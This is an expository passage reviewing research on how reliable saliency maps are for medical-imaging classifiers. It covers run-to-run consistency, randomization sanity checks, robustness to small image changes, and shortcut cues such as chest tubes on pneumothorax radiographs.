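The networks were DenseNet-121s trained to recognise edema on 77,483 radiographs from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. Their accuracy stayed close to 76 per cent from run to run. When the networks differed only in the random seed, their SHAP maps had a consistency of 0.33, meaning the simple classifier identified the right network about 83 per cent of the time. Integrated gradients had a consistency of 0.17, and the classifier was right about 92 per cent of the time.

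Watson and colleagues repeated the test on handwritten digits. Most of the neural networks had a consistency below 0.1, even though they read at least 95 per cent of the digits correctly. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, reached 0.94. Training a support vector machine has one best solution, so different runs produce almost the same model. Watson and colleagues did not test these machines on radiographs, so the result is not evidence that a hospital could get consistent maps by switching to them.

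The measure detects any systematic difference, however small. Suppose one network's maps always had a slightly brighter pixel in one corner. Logistic regression could use that pixel to identify which network produced each map, and the consistency would be 0, although nobody looking at the maps would see a difference. SSIM would hardly change. So the result is convincing evidence that retraining changes the maps systematically, but not that a radiologist would read them differently.

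In the overlays that Watson and colleagues printed for three sample radiographs, two networks' SHAP maps differed both over the heart and lungs and in the background, which contains no diagnostic information.

### Brain scans and skin photographs

Brain scans allow a more meaningful comparison, because software can align every brain to a standard atlas and add up the saliency in each named region. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained a network ten times to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on MRI, varying the starting weights and the order of the scans. The networks' accuracy, adjusted for the sizes of the two groups, ranged from 83 to 90 per cent.

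Eitel and Ritter averaged the guided backpropagation maps over all the patients each network had identified correctly. Even these averages differed from run to run. Only some highlighted the hippocampus, a region important for memory that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. In three of the ten averages, much of the saliency was in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

They then ranked the regions in each run by total saliency, by saliency per unit of volume, and by the ratio between patients and healthy people. For each ranking, they calculated what share of the top ten regions two runs had in common.

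| Average agreement on the top ten regions | Total | Per unit of volume | Patients relative to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Occlusion | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Gradient times input | 73% | 69% | 46% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation sends the network's score backwards and divides it among the neurons according to how active they were. Gradient times input multiplies each voxel's gradient by the voxel's value.

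The agreement of 97 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because large regions collect the most total saliency simply by containing more voxels. Here the white matter and the cerebellum received most of it. Maps of random noise would also rank the largest regions at the top every time. The comparison with healthy people is closest to what a neurologist would want to know, but agreement on it was the lowest for every method. This comparison is a ratio, so if a region has very little saliency in healthy people, a small change in that amount can double the result. Eitel and Ritter suspect that this explains part of the disagreement.

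Other work on Alzheimer's disease supports the same conclusion. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) describes training a network on maps of grey matter, which wastes away in the disease, then fixing the network's weights and training a mask that restores grey matter in patients' scans until the network classifies them as healthy. According to *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues found that retraining the network changed which regions the mask had to restore, although the network's performance stayed the same. Training the mask can also give different results from one run to the next, so differences between the networks may not account for all of the variation.

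In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), Young, Booth and colleagues trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The networks shared one basic architecture but differed in their training settings and the samples of images they learned from, so more than the random seed varied between them. The team compared three networks that all had an AUROC of 0.85. Their Grad-CAM maps and the maps from a version of SHAP varied by an average of 20 per cent in SSIM.

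Young and colleagues also made each map twice from the same network. The Grad-CAM maps were identical, but the SHAP maps had an average SSIM of 0.92 because this version of SHAP relies on random sampling. Some of the variation in SHAP maps between networks therefore comes from the method's own randomness. When Young and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones in the first layer they chose to randomize, the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps fell by 23 per cent, not much more than the difference between maps from equally accurate networks.

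Retraining can change localization scores as well. Du, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference*, trained small four-layer networks on CheXpert radiographs in five runs that differed only in the random starting weights. The overlap between the saliency maps and the radiologists' annotations varied substantially across the runs. The study had only 91 test images for six categories, and the networks chose the right category only about 60 per cent of the time, so the overlap might vary less with a stronger network and a larger test set. Even so, a localization score from a single training run depends partly on the random starting weights.

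### Changing the saliency method

In the experiments above, researchers mostly kept the saliency method fixed and changed the network. Elangovan and Ting asked whether the choice of method changes which architecture appears to have stable maps. They trained a DenseNet201, a ResNet50V2 and an InceptionV3 to classify chest radiographs as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. All three reached an AUROC above 0.99.

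In epochs 1 to 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), only the final layer's weights changed, and the other layers kept the weights they had learned from everyday photographs. From epoch 11, all the weights could change, which is called fine-tuning. Elangovan and Ting made a map of each test image at epoch 8 and another at epoch 19, kept the area of each map above 20 per cent of its range, and calculated the IoU of the two areas. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly at both epochs, which excluded cases where the diagnosis changed.

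The tests included two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map based on the gradient in that cell, while Grad-CAM++ gives the whole feature map one weight calculated from higher-order gradients.

| IoU between maps before and after fine-tuning | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

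InceptionV3 produces the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and method, so a claim that a model's explanations are stable makes sense only if it names the saliency method.

The reversal is weaker than it appears in the table. Elangovan and Ting weighted the classes so that rare ones counted more, so tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, made up 52.8 per cent of the result. Without this weighting, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, a difference they call negligible. If tuberculosis is left out and the other weights stay in proportion, DenseNet201 leads under LayerCAM too, by about 0.79 to 0.78.

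The results for individual classes give the same impression. Under both methods, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 for tuberculosis and lung opacity, and less stable for normal and COVID-19 images. The order of these two networks changed with the method only for pneumonia. ResNet50V2 was the least stable network in every class under both methods.

The method did have a large effect on how stable InceptionV3 appeared. Its IoU was lower under Grad-CAM++ than under LayerCAM in all five classes, and for COVID-19 it was 0.404 instead of 0.720. The COVID-19 maps therefore appeared to hardly change during fine-tuning with LayerCAM, but to change a lot with Grad-CAM++.

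The choice of similarity measure mattered at least as much. Elangovan and Ting also calculated the correlation between the two maps. Correlation uses all the values and needs no threshold. By this measure, ResNet50V2, the least stable network by IoU, was the most stable under both saliency methods. InceptionV3 had the highest IoU under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation (0.220).

A low threshold may explain the contradiction. If two thresholded maps each cover 80 per cent of the image and are otherwise unrelated, by chance they share 64 per cent of the image and together cover 96 per cent, so their IoU is 0.67. Broad maps can therefore have a high IoU even if their brightest areas are in different places.

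The experiment also differs from retraining because it compares two stages of one run for each network. Elangovan and Ting report no repeated runs, so a different random seed might produce a different order. At epoch 8, most of each network's weights were still those learned from everyday photographs. Fine-tuning is meant to change what such a network responds to, so a faithful map should change too.

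Other researchers have found that different saliency methods can give conflicting results for the same network. Elangovan and Ting cite a study by Krishna and colleagues (2024) in which 84 per cent of practitioners said they had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The practitioners had no agreed way to resolve these conflicts, so they relied on rules of thumb.

### When different maps are both correct

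Equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence. Suppose that in every training image of heart failure, the heart is enlarged and the lungs contain fluid to exactly the same degree. Let $x_1$ be the size of the heart and $x_2$ the amount of fluid, on the same scale. A network could learn any of these functions:

$$f_w(x) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every training image, the score and the loss are the same for every value of $w$. Training therefore does not favor any value, and the random seed may determine $w$. A gradient map assigns $w$ to the heart and $1-w$ to the lungs. The map will be correct for any $w$, but it will be concentrated on the heart if $w = 0.9$ and on the lungs if $w = 0.1$.

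The networks give different scores only when a patient has one sign without the other. For a patient with an enlarged heart and clear lungs ($x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$), one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Real radiographs contain many more than two signs that usually occur together, which would help explain why Zech and colleagues found that AUROCs stayed steady while predictions varied. The difference between the maps would also help a developer see which patients each network is likely to get wrong.

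Two networks tested by Young and colleagues had the same AUROC but disagreed about a lesion. The first correctly classified it as a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999, and the second classified it as a harmless mole with a confidence of 0.996. The second network's saliency map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which have nothing to do with the lesion. A saliency method that produced the same map for both networks would have hidden this fault.

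Watson and colleagues also attribute the inconsistency to the networks. They measured how well each set of maps predicted the effect of changing the input, and found that this accuracy was only weakly correlated with consistency. They argue that if the maps are faithful, the inconsistency must come from how the networks were trained. When they trained digit-reading networks from different seeds, the last layers were similar but the middle layers differed greatly. Their argument assumes that the maps are faithful, which a weak correlation does not establish.

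Occlusion maps give more direct evidence. In the experiment by Eitel and Ritter, the top ten regions by occlusion still differed between runs by 15 to 32 per cent, depending on the ranking, so the networks themselves must have responded differently when the same parts of the brain were hidden. The variation in the other maps may not all reflect differences between the networks. Gradient times input varied more than occlusion on every ranking, and it is hard to tell how much of the extra variation comes from the method.

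Clinicians see one map from one network. In the heart failure example, a doctor who sees a bright heart and dark lungs may conclude that the heart is what reveals the disease in this patient. The network with $w = 0.9$ does rely mostly on the heart, but the disease also shows in the lungs, and the doctor can't tell from the map that an equally accurate network would have highlighted them. If the hospital updates the network, the explanation for the same radiograph may change even when the diagnosis does not.

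I think both sides of this argument can be right, because they are about different uses of the map. 

### The stability principle

*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) proposes that any data analysis should predict new observations well, be feasible to compute, and give stable results. A result is stable if it remains acceptably consistent when someone changes the data or the model in ways justified by knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose. The purpose is to find out whether another researcher, making different but equally reasonable choices, would have reached a similar conclusion.

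Yu and Kumbier describe the alternatives as a collection of models $h^{(\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ ranges over a set $\Lambda$. The set can contain different network architectures or repeated runs of an algorithm that involves chance, which correspond to reproducibility and repeatability. Applied to saliency maps, the principle might require that

$$d\big(E(h^{(\lambda)}, x),\, E(h^{(\lambda')}, x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \lambda, \lambda' \in \Lambda$$

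where $E$ is the saliency method, $x$ the image, $d$ a measure of difference and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference that is acceptable. Only networks that predict well belong in $\Lambda$, since nobody needs the map of a bad classifier to agree with the map of a good one.

Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, list different measures of feature importance among the changes that an analyst should test, which in effect adds the choice of saliency method. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024) extends the framework to large medical AI models and reports that in earlier biomedical studies, changing the analysts' judgement calls could alter the results about as much as drawing a new random sample from the data.

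The principle does not specify $d$, $\varepsilon$ or $\Lambda$, which depend on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the map. Retraining is an appropriate change if the conclusion is that pneumonia shows up in the lower left lung, because a fact about the patient should not depend on a random seed. It is not appropriate if the conclusion is that this particular network responded to the lower left lung, because retraining replaces that network. A developer looking for faults in a finished classifier can therefore accept maps that change with retraining, but a doctor using the map as a guide to the disease cannot.

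Changing the saliency method is a reasonable test if the conclusion is only that a certain region mattered. Some disagreement between methods is expected because they measure different quantities, such as sensitivity and contribution. But few clinicians know which quantity they are looking at, and a conclusion that holds for only one of them is narrower than the overlay makes it appear.

How much two maps can acceptably differ should also depend on what they are used for. For a radiologist who wants to know which part of the lung to look at again, two maps agree well enough if their peaks are in the same lobe. For someone planning a biopsy, they would have to agree to within a few millimetres. An SSIM of 0.5 doesn't correspond to either requirement, so a study that reported how often the peak stays in the same lobe after retraining would be more useful to a hospital than one that reported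 only SSIM values.

### What averaging buys and hides

The simplest way to reduce variation between runs is to train several networks and average their outputs. If the runs vary independently, averaging $n$ of them divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. Zech and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten CheXNets at a time. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.543 to 0.169, close to the expected $0.543/\sqrt{10} = 0.172$. This method requires training and running ten networks instead of one.

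Maps can be averaged in the same way, and for some methods the result has a clear meaning. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j(x)\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_j(x)}{\partial x}$$

If a hospital uses the average score of ten networks, the average of their signed gradient maps is the correct gradient map for that score. The same holds for integrated gradients. Neither holds if software takes absolute values or rescales each map separately before averaging. If the hospital uses only one of the ten networks, the average map describes a different model from the one in use.

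Averaging does not necessarily make maps consistent by a strict standard. When Watson and colleagues combined three DenseNets by voting, the consistency of the SHAP maps was about 0.34, about the same as for single networks. Averaging also does not make the maps highlight the right areas, since the maps that Saporta and colleagues scored against radiologists already came from ensembles of 30 networks.

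Averaging the maps of several networks can also hide a fault. Suppose seven of ten networks rely on a lesion and three on a scanner marking, and each map is 1 in the region its network used and 0 elsewhere. The average map is then 0.7 at the lesion and 0.3 at the marking. If the software shows only areas above half the maximum (0.35), the marking disappears from the overlay, although it still determines three tenths of the score.

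Averaging over saliency methods could also let a bad method go unnoticed. Rewolinski and Yu's framework combines analyses that have each passed a reality check. Predictions can be checked against what happens, but a saliency map has no such outcome to compare it with. Elangovan and Ting doubt that a consensus is always desirable, and would rather find networks whose maps are stable under several methods before a hospital installs the networks.

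Showing the spread along with the average would avoid some of these problems. If five networks highlight a region at full strength and five don't highlight it, the average is 0.5, the same as when all ten highlight it at half strength. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a developer could see from a second overlay of the standard deviation that the networks disagree.

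## Whether the maps respond to the model and the image

Stability is evidence of a saliency map's reliability only if the map also changes when it should. A map that only traced the edges in an image, for example, would not change when the model did. Researchers test for this problem by erasing what a network has learned and redrawing its maps. They also alter the image slightly and compare the change in the map with the change in the prediction.

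### Erasing what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the randomization test that later medical studies copied. They drew a saliency map from a trained network, replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and drew a new map for the same image. Then they randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until they had randomized every layer. At each step they measured how similar the new map was to the original. For an Inception v3 network trained on everyday photographs, this took 17 steps.

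A saliency map should change when the model's weights change. In the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. In the experiments, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same on every network, even when all the weights were random.

If a method produces the same map for a trained network and an untrained one, the map cannot show what the network learned in training, including any shortcut. Such a map may still mark disease, because a method that traces edges will sometimes trace the edge of a lesion. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

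They explain the edges with a network that has one 3 by 3 filter $w$, a rectifier and a sum over all positions. The gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d \in N} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $N$ is the set of nine steps from a pixel to itself and its neighbours, $w_d$ is the filter's weight for step $d$, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the rectifier lets the signal through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, $a$ is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Along an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros differs from its surroundings, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random. On a radiograph, the ribs and the border of the heart could appear in a map for this reason alone.

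After the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of their values were scrambled. The method in effect multiplies each pixel by a gradient, so the image itself shapes the map. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 4 and 5. A trained network's gradients of 2, −1, 1 and −2 give a map of 0, 0, 4 and −10, while random gradients of −1, 3, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −8 and 5. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, but with opposite signs. Integrated gradients can therefore pass the test on signed values and still fail it on absolute values, which matters to clinicians whose software shows only absolute values.

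Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorized more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. They point out that if a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, it could not explain anything about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

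### The test on chest radiographs

Arun and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test on their InceptionV3 networks for pneumothorax and pneumonia. For each saliency method, they set a threshold by averaging the SSIM of 50 random pairs of the trained network's maps of different images. A method passed if randomizing the whole network brought the SSIM between the new and original maps below this threshold.

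| SSIM | Pneumothorax: random weights | Pneumothorax: pass mark | Pneumonia: random weights | Pneumonia: pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.250 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (fail) | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.230 (fail) | 0.212 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (fail) | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
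| XRAI | 0.814 (fail) | 0.631 | 0.723 (fail) | 0.646 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Some of these results were very close. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by 0.005, but its pass mark is the average of only 50 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.106, so its standard error is about 0.015. A different set of 50 pairs could have reversed the result. Plain gradients failed on pneumothorax by 0.011.

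XRAI failed more clearly, even though it had located disease best and was the most repeatable method in both collections. On pneumothorax, the map from a random network had an SSIM of 0.814 with the trained network's map, while the map from a second trained network had an SSIM of only 0.643. Erasing everything the network had learned therefore changed the map less than training a new network did. The score of 0.643 for two trained networks' maps of the same radiograph was also barely above the pass mark of 0.631, which was the SSIM between XRAI maps of two different images.

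Part of this may come from XRAI's segments, which depend only on the image. Two maps of one radiograph share the same possible borders, while a border in one patient's map often falls on a flat area in another's. This would raise XRAI's SSIM under random weights but not its pass mark, making the test harder for XRAI than for a pixel-by-pixel method.

XRAI's maps depended partly on training, since in both collections they located the disease significantly better with the trained network than with the random one. XRAI also passed a version of the test on bone radiographs in the 2024 paper by Venkatesh and colleagues. The chest results show that a map can look right and stay steady while much of its appearance comes from the radiograph. A radiologist would have trouble telling which parts of the map reflect the network.

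A method can also pass the test without being informative. SmoothGrad and its integrated-gradients version passed on pneumonia because training changed their maps, but their maps from the random network located the pneumonia significantly better than their maps from the trained one.

Guided backpropagation passed in both collections, although Adebayo and colleagues had found it insensitive to the weights. The two findings disagree less than they seem to, because Arun and colleagues judged the method only on the last step, when they randomized the bottom layer. Before that step, its SSIM was too high to pass, and on pneumothorax it ended only 0.004 below the threshold. Arun and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. The bottom layer's filters work directly on the pixels, so randomizing them may only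 have changed how the reconstruction looked. The earlier steps matter more to a developer because the upper layers combine simple patterns into a diagnosis, and randomizing those layers was not enough for a pass.

### Objections to the test

Critics of the test mostly accept its premise that a map should depend on the model, but they dispute whether a map that fails the test is always independent of the model.

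Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps can then match even if the saliency method works perfectly.

They write the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ as an average over tasks $t$:

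$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency method, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ a random one. The original experiments used only ordinary tasks, for which the difference may be small. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map had to look different from a random network's. In one task, they put two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Plain gradients did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

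This objection is probably weaker for chest radiographs. A pneumothorax usually covers a small part of an image full of other structures, so if a trained network relies on it, an accurate map should look quite unlike an untrained network's map. The objection would be stronger for a mammogram cropped around a mass, where the mass may be the only prominent object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement. A low SSIM counts as success, and the easiest way to get one is to draw noise. If two maps $A$ and $B$ have no covariance and equal average brightness, their SSIM is

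$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

If two maps consist of independent random values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has a variance of about 0.083, and with the usual constant $C_2 = 0.0009$ their SSIM is about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and the radiograph and drew new noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of networks with rectifiers are also noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

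This objection only partly applies to the chest radiograph test because of how its pass mark is set. Noise maps of two different patients would also have an SSIM near zero, which would lower the pass mark along with the score, so the noise program would pass only about half the time. The test is still unsuitable for ranking methods by SSIM, which is the use Binder and colleagues mainly criticize.

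They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its features during the test. Suppose the output is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part of the network, which still has its learned weights, and $g$ is the upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't either, whatever weights $g$ has. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the black border of a radiograph, the border should stay dark in the map however much the weights in the upper layers change.

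Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, by randomizing everything above its twelfth layer and drawing maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. In the maps, smooth areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant after randomization, and the outline of a fish stayed important. In ResNet-34, which has connections that carry signals past some layers, randomizing one layer's weights left the scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores. A map that changed completely would have been wrong, because the model had hardly changed.

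These arguments apply to the intermediate steps. At the last step, where Arun and colleagues judged the methods, $\phi$ is random too, so learned weights cannot explain why XRAI's maps stay similar. The architecture is unchanged, though, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that even an untrained convolutional network represents images in a useful way, so a map that does not depend on the weights may still carry some information about the network's design. Their test with shuffled labels avoids random layers, but it requires training another network, and the choice of task can still affect the result.

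The randomization test also conflicts with other evidence. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on that test, but much better when Binder and colleagues checked the maps by occluding parts of the image. Occlusion tests have faults too, so it's unclear which result to believe. Adebayo and colleagues presented the randomization test as a preliminary check "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and it seems most useful in that role. A clear failure, such as XRAI's on the chest radiographs, is a reason to find out what else is shaping the map before using it to explain a network.

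### Small changes to the image

Randomizing a whole network is a drastic change that no hospital would encounter. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) instead kept the network fixed and made small, hard-to-notice changes to the images. They used 191,229 chest radiographs from CheXpert and 7,022 brain MRI images.

If the map explains the prediction, a large change in one should come with a large change in the other. *Prediction–saliency correlation*, or PSC, measures this. According to *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), a summary published by the Radiological Society of North America, it is the Pearson correlation between the two changes:

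$$\text{PSC} = \operatorname{corr}\Big(D\big(p(x), p(\tilde{x})\big),\; D\big(S(x), S(\tilde{x})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one, $p$ the prediction and $S$ the saliency map. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A PSC of 1 means the changes in the prediction and the saliency map have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

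The sensitivity test used the alterations that changed the prediction while the map stayed nearly the same, and the robustness test used those that changed the map but not the prediction. Across seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and XRAI, the highest PSC on the chest radiographs was 0.25 for sensitivity (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). Squaring these correlations shows that even the best method's map changes shared only about 6 per cent of their variance with the prediction changes in the sensitivity test, and about 1 per cent in the robustness test.

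Zhang and colleagues designed the alterations to make the map or the prediction change without a matching change in the other. A low correlation therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens on ordinary radiographs. PSC also does not measure the size of the changes. If the maps changed in exact proportion to the predictions but by amounts too small to see, the PSC would be 1, but a doctor would still get no warning from the maps.

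Plain gradient maps can correctly stay the same when the image changes. A linear model has the same gradient map for every image, however much the score varies. A network with rectifiers is piecewise linear, so a small change to the image within one linear piece can change the score without changing the gradient. The map is still accurate, but if it is the same for a positive result and a negative one, it gives a clinician little reason for either.

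Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its internal workings. Their alterations reduced its AUROC by 8.6 per cent but did not affect its saliency map. A hospital using such a product could not have told from the map that the predictions had got worse. The experiment covered only one prototype, so it does not show how common the problem is among products on the market.

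The altered images were hard to identify by eye. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of chest radiographs and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8 per cent of the time. If they had to pick the altered image from each pair, guessing would have been right about half the time.

Ordinary image handling, such as compression, can also change the maps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten saliency methods and eight networks on three medical image collections. They applied JPEG compression, lower contrast and speckle noise, as well as deliberate alterations that kept the predicted class the same. The maps were often unstable, even when the change to the image was imperceptible. However, the probability a model assigns to a class can change even when the predicted class does not. If compression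 lowers the probability of a finding from 0.95 to 0.60, a faithful map might reasonably look different.

Some methods were consistently more robust to the deliberate alterations. Under ordinary noise, the most robust method depended on how Repetto and colleagues measured similarity. Some methods kept the value of each pixel nearly constant, while others kept the highlighted area in roughly the same place. A stable highlighted area is more useful to a radiologist deciding where to look again, even if individual pixel values change.

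## Whether a poor match is the fault of the map or the model

A saliency map may respond properly to the model and the image and still miss the lesion. Either the map misrepresents what the classifier relied on, or the classifier relied on something other than the lesion. A localization score does not distinguish between these cases, so a developer cannot tell from the score whether to replace the saliency method or retrain the classifier.

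### Four cases behind one score

Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored below the radiologists, but they note that the networks, Grad-CAM, or both may have been at fault. They describe four cases.

| | The map is true to the classifier | The map is false |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier relied on the lesion | Good match | Poor match |
| The classifier relied on something else | Poor match | Poor match |

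Three of the four cases should produce poor localization, so a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the map or the model is at fault. A high score can also mislead. Only one case should produce it, but a false map can land on the lesion by accident. Suppose a classifier detects enlarged hearts from a scanner marking in the corner, and the saliency method tends to highlight the middle of any radiograph. The map will cover the heart and score well. This combination is probably the most dangerous, because a high score gives nobody a reason to investigate.

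A little algebra shows how much a hit rate leaves open. Let $r$ be the share of images in which the classifier relied on the lesion, $t$ the share in which the map is true, and $c$ the chance that a false map hits the lesion anyway. If these are independent, the hit rate is

$$H = r\,t + c\,(1-t)$$

With $c = 0.1$, a hit rate of 0.5 could come from a classifier that always relies on the lesion and a method that is right 44 per cent of the time. It could also come from a perfect method and a classifier that relies on the lesion in half of the images. A box in a fixed position can find an enlarged heart every time, so $c$ may be close to 1 for that condition. The hit rate would then be high even if the classifier and the map were both always wrong. Researchers need separate evidence about the classifier or the map to tell which is at fault.

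### The chest tube

The best-studied case with separate evidence about a classifier involves chest tubes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors that a reproduction of CheXNet made on NIH radiographs. Many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest tube. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a tube, and 80 per cent had one. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a tube most need the diagnosis because they have not yet been treated.

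Other networks also perform worse on images without a tube. On Stanford radiographs, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.85 with tubes and 0.77 without. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained models on small pneumothoraces. With only a linear layer trained on top of each model, none did better than guessing on images without a tube.

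Pneumothorax size seems unlikely to explain these gaps. It could if doctors inserted tubes mainly for large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) recorded both size and tubes for 677 radiographs that showed a pneumothorax on one side. The lung was more than 2 centimetres from the chest wall in 28 per cent of the radiographs with tubes and in 32 per cent of those without.

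A tube appeared on 74.9 per cent of these radiographs, compared with 12.7 per cent of 2,302 radiographs from the same hospital without a pneumothorax. A program that detected tubes perfectly and ignored the lungs would therefore have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.749 - 0.127}{2} = 0.81$$

That is higher than the 0.778 that Rueckel and colleagues give as the limit for established algorithms trained on public data without outlines. They also tried an unfavourable pairing, comparing radiographs that showed a pneumothorax but no tube with radiographs that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. One of their prototypes could not tell the two groups apart at all. When every radiograph with a pneumothorax showed a tube and no other radiograph did, the same prototype's AUROC rose to as much as 0.856.

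This is strong evidence, obtained without saliency maps, that such classifiers rely partly on the tube, much of which can lie outside the radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax. A map that accurately showed this reliance would therefore score badly against the outline. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) reports examples from a vision transformer. On some radiographs, both Grad-CAM and a map built from the network's attention weights highlighted the tube instead of the pneumothorax. Averaged over thresholds, only 16 per cent of the area highlighted by the attention map lay inside the outlines, compared with 11 per cent for Grad-CAM. The classifier was probably responsible for part of this poor match, but patches 16 pixels wide would fit a thin strip of air poorly in any case.

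If the classifier is at fault, the remedy is to train it differently. Rueckel and colleagues trained their final version with outlines of every pneumothorax in the training data, whereas their earlier prototype had outlines for about half. The AUROC for cases without tubes rose from 0.601 to 0.831, and the advantage for cases with a tube shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. They had also added images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement.

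Researchers can look for shortcuts nobody has thought of by hiding the clinically relevant part of the image. A classifier that still performs well must be relying on something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of truth* (2024) with chest radiographs and retinal photographs, and found a possible shortcut in one glaucoma collection. However, the shape of the mask may itself be a clue, for instance if it follows the outline of an enlarged heart.

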